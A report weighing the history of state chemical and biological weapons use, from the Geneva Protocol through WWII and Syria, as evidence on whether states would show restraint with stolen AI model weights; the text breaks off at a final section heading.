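# State use of chemical and biological weapons as evidence on whether states show restraint

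## The weapons, the treaties and the claim about states

A foreign government that steals the weights of an AI company's most powerful model, the learned numbers that make up the model, can run it without the developer's safeguards. Some arguments about how tightly to guard AI models assume that such a government would be less likely than a terrorist group to use the model for mass killing. This report uses the term "restraint claim" for the assumption that deterrence and institutions keep states from using powerful capabilities for mass killing. Governments have had chemical and biological weapons for more than a century, and what they did with them is evidence on whether the claim is true.

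Specialists in biological weapons already reason in a similar way. In *Disincentivizing Bioweapons*, which Paxton edited (2024) for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, Jaime Yassif, Shayna Korol and Angela Kane argue that states generally have rational aims that a global biological catastrophe would not serve, while some non-state actors (terrorists, cults, criminals, lone individuals) may want one. They recommend keeping materials and expertise away from non-state actors, which usually lack money and trained staff. For states they recommend working on incentives, because a rich state can probably get the capability whatever anyone does. The restraint claim therefore matters a great deal, because the actors whose good sense it relies on are also the most capable ones.

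### What counts as a chemical, biological or toxin weapon

A chemical weapon is a toxic chemical intended to kill, injure or incapacitate through its action on living bodies, or a device built to release one. A biological weapon is a living agent such as a bacterium, or a virus, intended to cause disease by multiplying inside the victim. A toxin weapon uses a poison of the kind that plants, animals or microbes produce, whether natural or synthetic. A toxin is not alive, so it harms only those exposed to it and cannot start an epidemic.

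Both treaties define weapons largely by their purpose. Under Article II of the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), a toxic chemical is a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry, medicine or protection, and holds types and quantities that fit that purpose. Chlorine is therefore lawful in a tank at a waterworks but is a chemical weapon when loaded into a shell. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) applies a similar test to germs and toxins. These definitions cover a newly invented poison as soon as someone makes it for use as a weapon, but an inspector who finds a suspicious substance still has to work out what its owner intended it for.

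### What the three treaties forbid, and who checks

The oldest of the three treaties, the Geneva Protocol of 1925, is barely a page long. It forbids only the use of poison gas and germ weapons in war, so a state could join it and go on making and storing them. Zanders (2025), in *The 1925 Geneva Protocol*, points out that the parties made their promise to one another, much as in a contract. A party attacked with gas could therefore respond with gas, and the promise did not cover enemies outside the Protocol, colonies or insurgent groups. Several governments stated these exceptions in reservations when they joined. Trapp (2019), a chemist who had advised the negotiators of the CWC, judges in *Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* that the reservations largely reduced the Protocol to a promise not to use the weapons first.

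Zanders writes that most parties have since withdrawn their reservations to the Protocol, and that most countries and legal scholars now treat the ban on use as customary law, which binds even states that never signed. The Protocol has no inspectors of its own, but since 1987 the UN Secretary-General has had a procedure for sending experts to investigate an alleged attack when a member state asks. Yassif, Korol and Kane count three such investigations, all of alleged chemical attacks.

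The BWC, in force since 1975, goes much further than the Protocol on paper. Its parties commit never to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or retain biological or toxin weapons, and they must destroy any they have or divert them to peaceful purposes. The list of banned acts omits use, but the parties agreed in 1996 that the treaty forbids it too. The international lawyer Tuzmukhamedov observes in his *Introductory Note* (2021) to the treaty that the ban also applies outside armed conflict, because the text covers "hostile purposes" as well. Membership is close to universal, with 189 parties according to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *Biological Weapons Convention*.

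The BWC has no way of finding out whether a party is lying. UNIDIR's *Compliance & Enforcement in the Biological Weapons Regime* (2019), which the biosecurity scholar Filippa Lentzos wrote for the UN's disarmament research institute, traces how this came about. The British officials who produced the first draft thought a fully effective system of verification "beyond the wit of man to devise". Germs grow, so inspectors cannot account for them as they do for uranium, and equipment for making vaccines can also be used in a weapons programme. As a partial substitute, the British draft of 1969 would have had the UN Secretary-General investigate any alleged use and report to the Security Council. The United States and the Soviet Union weakened the draft, and the final text sends complaints straight to the Council, where any of the five permanent members (Britain, China, France, the United States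 and Russia, which inherited the Soviet seat) can veto an investigation of itself or an ally. As of 2019, no state had asked the Council for an investigation.

The parties have tried a milder route, consultation among themselves. In 1997 Cuba accused the United States of releasing crop-eating insects over Cuban territory, and the parties held a formal meeting to discuss the charge. Lentzos reports that both governments were satisfied with how the meeting went, but that it did not settle whether the accusation was true. Talks on adding a verification system collapsed in 2001. The parties set up a working group in 2022 to revisit the matter, but Prior (2026) reports in *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban* that the treaty still had no independent inspection body as of November 2026.

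The parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), in force since 1997, promise never under any circumstances to develop, produce, acquire, stockpile, transfer or use chemical weapons, or to help anyone else do so. A new party has 30 days to declare what weapons and production plants it has and where they are. It must then open the declared sites to inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, and destroy the weapons while they watch. The OPCW had 193 member states when its annual conference opened in November 2026, as TASS reported in *OPCW kicks off conference in The Hague*.

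Trapp describes three types of OPCW inspection. Routine inspections check declared sites against the declarations, so they are good at confirming what a government has admitted but poor at finding what it has hidden. A party that suspects cheating can request a challenge inspection of a particular place, which goes ahead unless three quarters of the OPCW's Executive Council, its governing committee, vote to stop it. The BWC has no similar rule. Inspectors can also investigate an alleged attack to establish whether someone used a chemical weapon and, if possible, where it came from.

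The CWC is far better than the BWC at establishing the facts of a violation, but only somewhat better at penalising the violator. Under Article XII, the member states can suspend an offender's rights under the treaty, recommend collective measures against it and take grave cases to the UN General Assembly and the Security Council. Only the Security Council, not the OPCW, can authorise force, so a serious violation of the CWC may be subject to the same five vetoes as a violation of the BWC.

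### Punishment, denial and norms

Treaties restrain states partly by strengthening other sources of restraint, such as deterrence by punishment, which discourages an act by threatening to penalize it afterwards. In July 2026, for example, Britain announced sanctions on seven Russian scientists and two laboratories that it linked to two poisonings, as Asharq Al-Awsat reported in *Britain Sanctions Russian Scientists Behind Chemical Attacks* (2026). Such sanctions come too late to protect the victims. If they deter future attacks, they do so by leading governments that consider one to expect punishment.

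That expectation depends on how likely a government thinks investigators are to identify it, how likely other states are to act on the finding, and how much their action would hurt. The first of these is the problem of attribution, which means identifying the attacker with enough confidence to act. The two probabilities multiply, so if a government sees an even chance of exposure, and an even chance that exposure leads to a penalty, it will give the penalty only a quarter of its full weight. These figures are invented, but they show why a severe threat can deter so little. Inspectors can raise the chance of exposure but have very little influence over whether other governments then act, and Yassif, Korol and Kane insist that a state must expect both exposure and action before the threat deters it.

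Deterrence by denial discourages an act by making it unlikely to succeed. If an army gives every soldier a gas mask and a protective suit, its enemy has less to gain from using gas. Whether this works for disease is disputed. *Disincentivizing Bioweapons* (Paxton and Yassif, 2024) summarises Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's argument that defences against biological attack are too weak to discourage anyone, and that boasting of them could tempt states and terrorists to acquire the weapons. She would rather persuade governments that biological weapons are hard to develop and bring little benefit for the effort. This would also lower the benefit they expect, but it does not depend on having good defences.

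A norm, or taboo, is a shared belief that a weapon is illegitimate, and it can hold even where the weapon would be useful. For example, an officer who could clear a tunnel with gas, and who fears no reprisal, might never consider giving the order. The early diplomacy that Zanders recounts shows that such a belief can depend little on military judgement. In 1920 Britain asked a League of Nations commission of military officers about poison gas. The officers found gas cruel but, if used only on combatants, no crueller than certain other ways of fighting, and they declined to draft a ban. The League's Council condemned gas anyway, because the press knew that the subject was on the agenda.

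These sources of restraint are hard to tell apart while no one uses the weapons, since a government that leaves its gas in storage looks the same whatever its reason. But they should fail under different conditions. Fear of punishment should weaken when the victim has no powerful friends, or when the attacker can plausibly deny the act. Deterrence that relies on the target's defences should fail against people who have no masks. A norm should hold in both situations, so if governments use these weapons whenever they expect to go unpunished, the norm was doing little to restrain them.

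### Four claims in one

The restraint claim sounds like a single statement, but four different ones tend to travel under its name:

- States do not build these weapons.
- States do not lose control of them, whether by accident or by theft.
- States do not use them.
- States do not use them for mass killing, that is, in attacks that kill, or are meant to kill, hundreds of people or more.

Only the last is the restraint claim proper. The others matter because it is easy to mistake evidence about them for evidence about it.

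The unqualified claim that states do not build these weapons is false. Paxton and Yassif cite a survey by W. Seth Carus of the 44 countries suspected of pursuing biological weapons since 1915. He judged that 18 probably never had a programme, three only considered one, and 23 had one or probably did. Most of the 23 had abandoned their efforts by the time they joined the BWC, which is equally consistent with the treaty restraining them and with governments signing once they had lost interest. Having a programme also does not prove that a state intended to kill on a large scale. Lentzos describes most past programmes as small, short-lived and unsophisticated, and names only the United States and the Soviet Union as known to have had the means to cause mass casualties. Yassif, Korol and Kane list motives other than mass killing: suspicion of a rival's laboratories, the wish for a cheap deterrent,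 a covert attack on an enemy's economy, or the momentum of a bureaucracy that nobody in power directed to build weapons.

Losing control of these weapons is a different kind of failure, because deterrence works by influencing decisions, and a leak is an accident. A government can fear retaliation, respect the taboo and still run a laboratory with a faulty filter. A leak may kill hundreds of people, but it does not count as mass-casualty use because no attack has taken place.

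One case of a government poisoning a dissident with a chemical or biological weapon is enough to refute the claim that states do not use these weapons. It does not show whether the same government would poison a city, because poisoning one person is easier to deny and likely to draw a milder response.

The four statements are therefore only partly independent. A state that gasses a town has shown that states use the weapons, and it must first have built or otherwise obtained them. However, a government that runs secret weapons laboratories for twenty years and never releases anything has refuted the statement about building but not the two about use. Among the historical cases, the Soviet biological weapons programme bears chiefly on building, and the 1979 leak at Sverdlovsk bears on control. Assassinations with the nerve agents VX and Novichok and the frog toxin epibatidine bear on use,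 while the Iraqi and Syrian chemical attacks bear on mass killing.

The question about the stolen model is whether states are less likely than terrorists to commit mass killing, which depends on how often each has tried and succeeded. Even a clear case of mass killing by a state would show only that states sometimes do it. A long record of abstention would not by itself show that deterrence and institutions restrain states, as the claim holds, because states may have abstained for other reasons. Emma Curran and Nir Eyal, also in Paxton's collection, argue that the most contagious engineered pathogens are too uncontrollable to have any value to a state for attack or deterrence. If they are right, a state might leave such a pathogen alone simply because it is useless, and its abstention would be very weak evidence of how it would treat a capability that it could aim.

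## The case that deterrence and treaties restrain states

Not using a weapon is better evidence of restraint when armies see a use for it, as they did for poison gas in 1939. The political scientist Jeffrey Legro (1994), in *Military Culture and Inadvertent Escalation in World War II*, found that every participant credited gas with significant military value. Britain and Germany both prepared for gas warfare, yet neither used gas on the other's forces in nearly six years of fighting. Price and Tannenwald (1996), in *Norms and Deterrence*, call this the most studied case of non-use and report that nearly all historians give the same three causes: the two sides threatened each other with retaliation, governments and the public abhorred gas, and the armies were not ready to use it.

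These causes overlap, but fear of retaliation and a norm against using the weapons should protect different people, and an army's dislike of gas protects whoever it is fighting.

### Fear of retaliation

Suppose both sides have gas and each knows the other does. A general who uses it first gains surprise, but the enemy soon replies with gas of its own. From then on, both armies fight in masks and both countries' cities are at risk for the rest of the war. Because these harms would far outlast the advantage of surprise, neither side starts. This is deterrence by punishment, and the punishment is "in kind", meaning with the same sort of weapon.

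The threat of retaliation had to outweigh a real incentive to use chemical weapons first. Legro cites General Ochsner, the head of German chemical warfare, who argued that even when both sides are equally well prepared, the attacker has the advantage because he chooses the time, place and scale.

Allied leaders made their threats in public. In October 1942 the US Army's *Chemical Warfare Bulletin* (1942) reprinted President Roosevelt's warning that if Japan went on using gas against China or any other ally, it would face "retaliation in kind and in full measure". Churchill made a similar pledge to Stalin that year, promising that the Allies would use gas on Germany if Germany used it on the Soviet army. Legro reports that the pledge alarmed the British chiefs of staff, who could not check a Soviet claim of such an attack. A false report could have led them to start a gas war, so attribution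 was already a problem for deterrence in 1942.

Legro (2000), in *Why Were Chemical Weapons Not Used in World War II?*, writes that fear of Allied retaliation had a significant influence, at least on the German armed forces. He also gives reasons unrelated to deterrence: many of Germany's newest agents were not yet in a deliverable form when the war began, raw materials were running short, and conventional attacks were succeeding. On the Allied side, EuropeNow's *Holding Their Breath* (2024), a review of Marion Girard Dorsey's history of Allied policy, stresses that enemy use was always going to be the trigger for Allied use of gas. John Ellis van Courtland Moon (1996), in *United States Chemical Warfare Policy in World War II*, considers this account of automatic retaliation a little too simple, because American conduct sometimes conflicted with declared policy.

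### A norm that sets gas apart

Fear of retaliation does not fully explain why states refrained from using gas. Britain and Germany also had good reason to fear air raids on their cities, yet they bombed each other's cities. Price and Tannenwald ask why fear of retaliation should have deterred gas attacks when it did not deter incendiary bombing or submarine attacks on civilian ships. They argue that decades of diplomacy had already marked gas as a weapon that states might not use at all, so using it first meant breaking a limit that every state recognized.

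*A genealogy of the chemical weapons taboo* (Price, 1995) tries to explain how gas, out of countless new weapons, came to carry this stigma. A genealogy, in Price's sense, traces how people came to treat a practice as unacceptable, without assuming that they had a good reason at the start. Luck played a large part in the case of gas. The Hague Conference of 1899 banned shells that spread asphyxiating gas before anyone had developed one, and the delegates agreed largely because they thought the ban unimportant. Germany's chlorine attacks in 1915 then defeated its purpose. After the war, however, the American and British chemical industries, which wanted protective tariffs, and the armies' gas departments, which wanted to survive, campaigned with wildly exaggerated accounts of what gas would do in the next war. These accounts frightened the public into wanting gas banned.

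At the Washington Conference of 1921–22, a subcommittee of experts unanimously advised treating gas like any other weapon. The US Secretary of State, Charles Evans Hughes, pushed through an absolute ban on first use instead. The delegates accepted it partly because it seemed only to repeat the promise made in 1899. The resulting treaty never came into force, but its wording became the basis of the Geneva Protocol of 1925. Each ban made the next one easier to agree to, whether or not states had complied with the earlier one.

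On this account, the norm against gas had most of its effect long before any leader had to decide whether to use it. Because gas was disreputable, armies never made it a standard weapon. When war came, they were poorly prepared to use it, and their leaders saw using it first as a grave political step. A historian who reads only wartime memoranda will find generals worrying about supplies and reprisals, and may miss that the norm had kept supplies short.

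The American campaign in the Pacific is the hardest case for the retaliation theory. Japanese soldiers had dug into caves and tunnels, where gas would have been very effective, and Price and Tannenwald maintain that Japan posed no threat of retaliation in kind. Yet the Americans burned the defenders out with flamethrowers and did not use gas. That choice is hard to explain on humanitarian grounds, which suggests that a taboo can hold even when neither calculation nor mercy would rule out a weapon.

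The case is strong but less clean than they make it. America's allies were exposed even if its own troops were not. Legro notes that in 1942 British planners thought India vulnerable to Japanese gas, although the danger had passed by 1944. Opinion among American soldiers was also more mixed than the word "taboo" suggests. *Military Attitudes on the Chemical Weapons Taboo* (2024) draws on a survey of enlisted men in Hawaii in 1944, when the United States was fighting an enemy that had already gassed the Chinese. It found that 24 per cent favoured using gas first and another 67 per cent favoured it only in retaliation. Most of them therefore drew a line at first use, in the middle of a total war. But about nine in ten would have used gas in some circumstances, which looks more like a rule of reciprocity than like revulsion. (Men who had been through tear gas in training were less keen.)

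Price also finds evidence for the norm in the conduct of governments that break it. Germany defended gas as a humane weapon in the First World War, but Italy in the 1930s and Iraq in the 1980s did not. In *Taboo or not taboo* (2013) he argues that even the large attack in Syria that year reinforced the taboo, because both sides denied responsibility and the outcry was so wide. Denial is ambiguous evidence, though, because a government that feels no shame will still deny an attack if it expects sanctions or air strikes. Denials do establish that other people's disapproval has consequences that governments want to avoid, so the norm can restrain a leader who does not share it, provided that he expects to be caught.

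### Armies that disliked gas

Legro's own explanation is what he calls organisational culture, an army's settled beliefs about the right way to fight. These beliefs determine which weapons get money, training and a place in the war plans. In a crisis, a neglected weapon is a poor option, and the officers advising the government don't want it used. Officers who like a weapon also take an enemy accident for a deliberate attack and press for a reply, while those who dislike it find an innocent explanation.

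Neither the British nor the German army wanted to use gas in the Second World War. British officers remembered civilian chemists interfering with their battles in the First World War, and their army, built around traditional regiments, looked down on technical weapons. German doctrine relied on fast movement and encirclement, which gas hindered by slowing advances, clogging supply lines and producing casualties who needed intensive care.

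Chance put these attitudes to the test several times:

- In 1939 Polish troops defending the Jaslo bridge killed several Germans with mustard gas. The German command assumed, correctly, that the Polish high command had not ordered it. When the Foreign Ministry wanted to use the incident as propaganda, General Halder stopped it.
- In the summer of 1941 German units sent in five reports of Soviet gas attacks, and twelve soldiers had mustard gas wounds. Their superiors conceded that the Soviets had perhaps dropped a single gas bomb, and otherwise let the matter go.
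- In December 1943 German bombers hit an American ship in the Italian port of Bari that was carrying 2,000 mustard gas bombs. Legro puts the dead at some 1,000 civilians as well as soldiers, many of them killed by contaminated water and air. The Allies covered it up.
- At Anzio a German shell struck an Allied store of chemical munitions, and a cloud of gas drifted towards the German lines. The Allied commander sent word that it was an accident, and his opponent believed him.

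Any one of these could have served as a pretext. Legro strengthens the argument by comparing gas with submarine attacks on merchant ships and the bombing of civilians, which governments had also tried to restrict between the wars. Both of those restrictions broke down early. A German submarine sank the liner *Athenia* on the day Britain declared war, against explicit orders, and its captain came from a service that had trained for such attacks. Britain's air force believed in bombing enemy morale and lobbied for permission to do it. All three kinds of warfare belonged to the same war and had the same stakes, so the stakes cannot explain why only the restriction on gas survived. Legro examined seven situations in which an accident might have led to escalation, and judges that organisational culture correctly predicts the outcome in every one.

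That is an impressive score, but Legro scored his own theory, and his test is about accidents. It explains why a stray shell did not start a gas war, but it doesn't show whether a government would have ordered one deliberately. In deliberate decisions, dislike of gas is hard to separate from fear of it. Halder, for example, seems to have stopped the propaganda because he was afraid it might start a gas war.

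### Why Europe was spared and China was not

Japan used both chemical and biological weapons in the same period. Its army secretly began making poison gas in 1929 and used it extensively against the Chinese, according to Wakabayashi's *Research Notes on Japanese Poison Gas Warfare in China*. *The 1925 Geneva Protocol: China's CBW Charges Against Japan* (Guillemin 2017) recounts how Chinese delegates complained to the League of Nations in 1937 of mustard gas attacks on defenceless troops between Shanghai and Nanjing, and submitted documents in 1938. The League reminded its members that the civilised world had rejected chemical weapons. From 1941, China also accused Japan of spreading plague in Chinese cities and killing hundreds of people, but British and American experts dismissed the reports as not credible.

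Treaty membership does not explain who used gas. Japan and the United States had both refused to join the Geneva Protocol, but only Japan used gas. Italy had joined, yet it gassed Ethiopian soldiers and civilians from December 1935.

The best evidence about motive comes from two Japanese orders a year apart. Far Outliers' *Legacies of Japan's Biochemical Warfare* (2005), a blog post reproducing a historian's account, relates that in July 1940 Emperor Hirohito approved a request to let the army commander in southern China use poison gas. In July 1941, when Japanese troops moved into southern French Indochina, the army's chief of staff explicitly forbade it. An army's culture hardly changes in a year. Different men were behind the two orders (Prince Kan'in made the request in 1940, and Sugiyama issued the ban), so a change of opinion at the top may have played a part. But the likely enemy had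 also changed, because an attack in Indochina might bring in Western powers that could answer with gas. The historian infers that fear of retaliation was the motive, writing "presumably", and does not quote a document that states it. Still, this explains the change much better than the army's culture or a norm against gas does. An army that disliked gas would not have asked to use it in China, and a norm against gas as such would have forbidden it there too.

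Price and Tannenwald's reply is that the norm never covered everyone. The 1899 declaration bound its parties only in wars with one another, and Italy defended its conduct by claiming that Ethiopia was not worthy of the rank of a civilised nation. Perhaps leaders felt bound only towards "civilised" opponents. But in the 1930s most of the people whom the great powers called uncivilised also had no gas to retaliate with, so this explanation and deterrence usually predict the same thing.

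Germany's war in the east suggests that fear of retaliation restrained its use of gas. Nazi leaders regarded the Soviet peoples as racially inferior and let Soviet prisoners die in enormous numbers, yet Germany did not begin gas warfare against the Soviet army, which could retaliate and had Churchill's pledge that Britain would respond with gas too. The Nazis did murder Jews and other prisoners in gas chambers, and these victims had no means of retaliating.

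Fear of retaliation is therefore the one mechanism that explains both the restraint in Europe and the attacks in China. The norm and the armies' distaste still explain things that fear does not, such as why the belligerents gave up gas and not bombing, and why accidents stayed accidents. But this is an uncomfortable result for the restraint claim, because the deterrent protected only those who could strike back or had an ally ready to do it for them. Even that second kind of protection was thin. For all Roosevelt's warning, the Allies never retaliated for the gassing of the Chinese, and Legro reports that in 1944 the British chiefs of staff were still refusing to accept the evidence for it. Nor did punishment come later. Guillemin shows that prosecutors at the Tokyo war crimes trial dropped the Chinese charges under the influence of US military intelligence. (Whether a threat of retaliation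 stopped Iraq from using gas in 1991 is a separate dispute.)

### The end of the declared stockpiles

The best institutional evidence for restraint came on 7 July 2023, when the United States destroyed the last munition in its declared chemical arsenal, at a plant in Kentucky. The OPCW (2023) confirmed that every stockpile declared by a member state had now been destroyed, and that it had verified the destruction of 72,304.34 tonnes of chemical weapons since 1997. In a 2023 editorial, VOA, the US government's broadcaster, noted that this was the first time an international body had verified the destruction of an entire category of declared weapons of mass destruction.

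This took governments great effort. The American work alone lasted more than thirty years, and states do not usually work that long on something merely symbolic. However, the same editorial calls the American stockpile "obsolete", which weakens the evidence, because a state can more easily keep a promise to give up weapons it no longer wants.

The word "declared" also excludes anything a member state has hidden, and SpaceWar's report on the announcement noted that some states are believed to keep secret reserves. It excludes the four countries that had not joined the treaty, as well as old and abandoned munitions in the ground or at sea. Most importantly, it describes stocks on one day and not the ability to make more, and the OPCW's own statement refers to recent uses of toxic chemicals as weapons.

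Destroying the stockpiles also removed the deterrent that worked best in the Second World War, the threat to answer gas with gas. A state that has kept its promise must now threaten something else, such as air strikes, sanctions or, for a few states, nuclear weapons, and an enemy may doubt that it would go so far over a chemical attack on somebody else.

### The same argument applied to AI

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) apply this reasoning to stolen AI models. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then the head of Scale AI, a company that supplies training data. They want AI companies to protect their model weights well enough to stop well-resourced terrorists and ideologically motivated employees, but they think security against a superpower is implausible. They argue that it would take years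 of extreme effort and would drive out the foreign researchers American companies depend on.

They add a claim about the relative danger. Theft by a rival superpower is concerning, they write, but "the public release of WMD-capable model weights may pose a far greater threat". Their reason is that release would put the model in the hands of terrorists and other hostile non-state actors, who are "far more likely to create bioweapons". Spelled out, with the steps that they leave implicit, the argument runs:

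1. Anyone who holds the weights can remove the safeguards and use the model to help make a weapon of mass destruction. (This is a technical question, and the history of chemical and biological weapons cannot settle it.)
2. Nobody can undo a public release, whereas a superpower that steals the weights will keep them to itself. (History can test whether governments keep control of dangerous things.)
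3. A superpower with the weights is far less likely than a terrorist group to make biological weapons, because other states can deter it. (History can test this, and most of the argument rests on it.)
4. Terrorists have killed relatively few people with such weapons because they lacked the skill, and the model would supply it. (History can test the first half. The second half needs measurements of uplift.)
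5. Shutting out a superpower's spies would cost more than the added safety is worth. (This is a judgement about policy, and it depends on the answer to step 3.)

Part of the conclusion holds even if step 3 is wrong. A public release gives the weights to every government and every terrorist, so if the danger is that somebody will make a weapon, release must be at least about as bad as theft by one state. But the claim that release is far worse, and the advice not to try to keep superpowers out, both depend on step 3.

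The claim also covers only some states. Hendrycks and colleagues define "rogue actors" as terrorist groups and small pariah states, so they expect some governments to behave badly. A gas attack by a small pariah state would not refute their claim, but it would refute the broader claim that states in general show restraint.

"Superintelligence Strategy" argues that deterrence constrains the intent of superpowers, but that terrorists are less predictable, so their capabilities must be limited. The deterrent it describes at length, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, is a threat to sabotage any AI project by which a rival seeks to dominate the others. It does not threaten a state that quietly uses a stolen model to design a pathogen. For that case the paper has to rely on older deterrents, and the record of the Second World War suggests that those work between great powers but do little for a weak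 country with no protector.

The phrase "create bioweapons" is a further difficulty. Taken literally, it means that a superpower would not make the weapons, and the record is evidence against this, since on Lentzos's account the two most capable programmes belonged to the Cold War superpowers. The argument would have to be that a superpower might well make such weapons but would not use them.

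## The case that states hold back only when it suits them

Fear of retaliation protected the great powers' armies from gas in the Second World War, but it did not protect the Chinese. Sceptics of the restraint claim think this is the general rule. Carnegie Council's *The Living Legacy of WWI* (2018), an interview with the writer Zach Dorfman, describes how gas disappeared from wars between great powers after 1918 but was used in regional and lopsided ones, and how states were more likely to gas a people the weaker it was.

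Sceptics disagree about why states hold back. Some point to rulers' fear of losing power, and others to the weapons' limited usefulness. Another view is that leaders' orders matter less than what escapes from their laboratories.

### When the regime is at stake

Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, has a theory of "regime security", which holds that authoritarian governments also acquire and use chemical and biological weapons against threats at home, such as coups, insurgencies and domestic rivals. Most writing on why states acquire these weapons focuses on foreign threats, and he thinks it leaves out this important motive. Pandora Report's *Koblentz on Viral Warfare, Cyber Security, Chem/Bio, and Nuclear Weapons Accidents* (2013) summarises the theory, which he illustrates with South Africa and Iraq. He warns that anyone who ignores the domestic motive may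 choose the wrong way to deter such a government.

A domestic enemy changes the ruler's calculation in two ways. Insurgents, and the towns that shelter them, usually have no gas to answer with. And a ruler for whom defeat means prison or death will put up with a lot of punishment to avoid it. Suppose gas would raise his chance of staying in power from 60 to 70 per cent. If the expected penalty is an air strike that wrecks a runway and a few planes, he may go ahead even if he is certain that the strike will come. A threat that would cut his chance of survival by fifteen points should stop him. (These numbers are invented.)

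Jeffrey Knopf, who wrote a book on Syria with Matthew Moran and Wyn Bowen, makes a similar argument. He told Sierra Abukins in an interview that Bashar al-Assad, Syria's ruler until 2024, was fighting for survival, whereas the United States was only enforcing a norm. Knopf and his co-authors call the usual American method "resolve plus bombs", meaning tough talk followed by a few missiles, and they think the threatened punishment was too small. They also think a threat needs an assurance. "One more step and I'll shoot" works only on someone who believes he will be safe if he stands still. Washington had already said it wanted Assad gone, so he had less reason to think that obeying would save him.

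Prosecution is a weaker threat still. The political scientists James Hollyer and Peter Rosendorff argue in *Using chemical weapons is a risky move* (Almendron, 2017) that leaders are likely to face legal punishment for such crimes only after they lose office. A leader who means to fight to the end can therefore ignore most of the threat. The two had earlier used this reasoning to explain why autocrats with the worst records seem to be among the readiest to sign the UN convention against torture. A ruler who signs and then tortures people shows his opponents that he doesn't expect ever to face a court. Using gas sends the same message, that he will neither negotiate nor leave. If they are right, the taboo has a perverse effect, because the world's horror helps make the message convincing.

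The regime-security argument is too flexible, because it can be made to fit almost any attack after the event. Quillen (2026), in *Coercing Syria on Chemical Weapons*, a review of the book by Moran, Bowen and Knopf, remarks that the argument sometimes seems to assume that if Assad used the nerve agent sarin, he must have felt threatened. The argument also doesn't easily explain why Assad used no gas at the end of the war, when rebels closed in on the capital. The book's explanation is that he fell too fast and his army was too weak. Other motives fit the same attacks. Walter, in *The Logic Behind Assad’s Use of Chemical Weapons*, argued in 2013 that Assad wanted to prove that the Americans would never intervene. She concluded that he had no reason to use gas again, but he did.

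Older cases suggest that the victim's weakness matters more than the ruler's desperation. Japan's government was not fighting for survival when its army began using gas against the Chinese. Hitler's government was fighting for survival in 1945, yet it did not use gas against the armies advancing on Berlin. A ruler who is not deterred by the prospect of a trial years later may still fear immediate retaliation with gas against his troops.

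### When the weapon is not much use

Strong states have also held back from gassing enemies who could not reply in kind, even when they had little punishment to fear. According to the low-utility argument, they did so because gas wasn't worth the trouble. The historian Bret Devereaux makes this argument most bluntly in ACOUP's *Collections* (2020), an essay on his blog. He compares gas with whatever else the army could have fired. A mask and suit cost less than a soldier's rifle, but no armour a person can carry will stop a one-ton bomb. The best modern armies win by moving fast, and contaminated ground slows the attacker too. So gas does less than explosives against another good army, and it isn't needed against a poor one, which explosives and speed are already enough to defeat.

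This leaves the armies that can't fight in the modern way, because they lack the equipment or training, or because the dictator doesn't trust his junior officers to think for themselves. They end up in sieges and trench lines, facing people who have no protection against gas. Devereaux argues that this is why Iraq and Syria used it. *The Military Logic Behind Assad's Use of Chemical Weapons* (O'Brien and Stein, 2018) agrees that gas made up for the weakness of Assad's army, and stresses how well it suited a strategy of terrorising whole populations. *Nowhere to Hide* (Schneider and Luetkefend, 2019) likewise treats gas as part of a campaign of collective punishment.

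Devereaux's best evidence is which treaties powerful states join. The United States, Russia, China and India have all stayed out of the bans on landmines and cluster munitions, but all four joined the CWC. He infers that they expect to need landmines and cluster bombs but not gas. John Mueller, in a 2013 essay for the Cato Institute, an American think tank, thinks the armies of the First World War were mostly glad to be rid of gas, which had caused less than one per cent of battle deaths. He quotes the official British history's conclusion that gas "made war uncomfortable … to no purpose". If the low-utility argument is right, the ban is safe only while chemical weapons remain inferior to explosives. Devereaux expects chemical warfare to "come screaming back" if some development makes them better.

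There are good objections to this argument. Leaders act on what they believe at the time, even if a later historian thinks they were wrong, and Legro's evidence suggests that the armies of the Second World War thought gas was useful. Devereaux doubts that Stalin would have passed up a weapon that could win the war when the Germans were near Moscow. That is probably true, but gas could have been useful even if it couldn't win the war.

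Gas may also have low value partly because of the norm. Most new weapons have serious faults, and armies refine them until they find a use for them. American Legion's *The World's Red Line* includes the argument that political pressure cut this process short for gas. Price's history supports this argument, since it describes gas becoming disreputable before armies had made it a standard weapon. So an army may see no use for gas partly because it never tried very hard to find one.

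### How to tell low value from a taboo

Generals might leave gas in storage because a norm restrains them or because the weapon is of little use. If the weapon improves, generals restrained by a norm should still leave it in storage, while those who merely found it of little use should start using it once it beats the alternatives. The best test would be a government with a plainly superior chemical or biological weapon, an enemy unable to retaliate and no fear of exposure. If that government still abstained, it would be strong evidence for a norm. The American campaign in the Pacific comes closest to this, but it isn't a clean test because America's allies were vulnerable to retaliation.

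Curran and Eyal pointed to the defect of contagious germs as weapons, which is that an attacker cannot control their spread. A state that found a way to confine a disease to its enemies would lose that reason to hold back, but any norm against spreading disease would still apply.

History seldom offers a clean test, so researchers have turned to surveys. In January 2023, Allison, Herzog and Sukin (2026, *Too brutal for war*) asked 1,046 American adults to judge hypothetical military strikes. The strikes varied at random in expected civilian casualties, effectiveness and type of weapon, which let the researchers separate the effect of each. Casualties mattered most, and effectiveness mattered too. But when both were equal, people preferred conventional weapons to chemical ones and chemical weapons to biological ones, with nuclear weapons last. They often supported a strike with a more acceptable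 weapon over one that was more effective or killed fewer people. These choices are hard to explain as a pure calculation of usefulness, at least among the public, though leaders who answer to nobody may think differently.

Surveys can also overstate how many people sincerely oppose chemical weapons. The Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy (2022) describes a study that used a "list experiment", in which people say how many statements on a list they agree with but not which ones. Researchers add the sensitive statement to some people's lists and compare the averages. About 10 per cent of Americans openly supported using chemical weapons in war, and another 15 per cent or so supported it privately but hid this when asked directly. Hiding it shows that they know the view is shameful, which is itself a sign of a norm, but that kind of norm would not restrain a leader who could give the order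 in secret.

The low-utility view predicts that states will lose interest in these weapons once they have something better. Allison and colleagues cite a finding by Horowitz and Narang that states seeking weapons of mass destruction as a deterrent become much less interested in chemical and biological weapons after they get nuclear weapons. However, *The Myth of the Poor Man's Atomic Bomb* (Poor Toulabi, 2021) treats the data behind that finding as a case study in threat inflation, so the finding is weak evidence for the view.

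### Harm that nobody ordered

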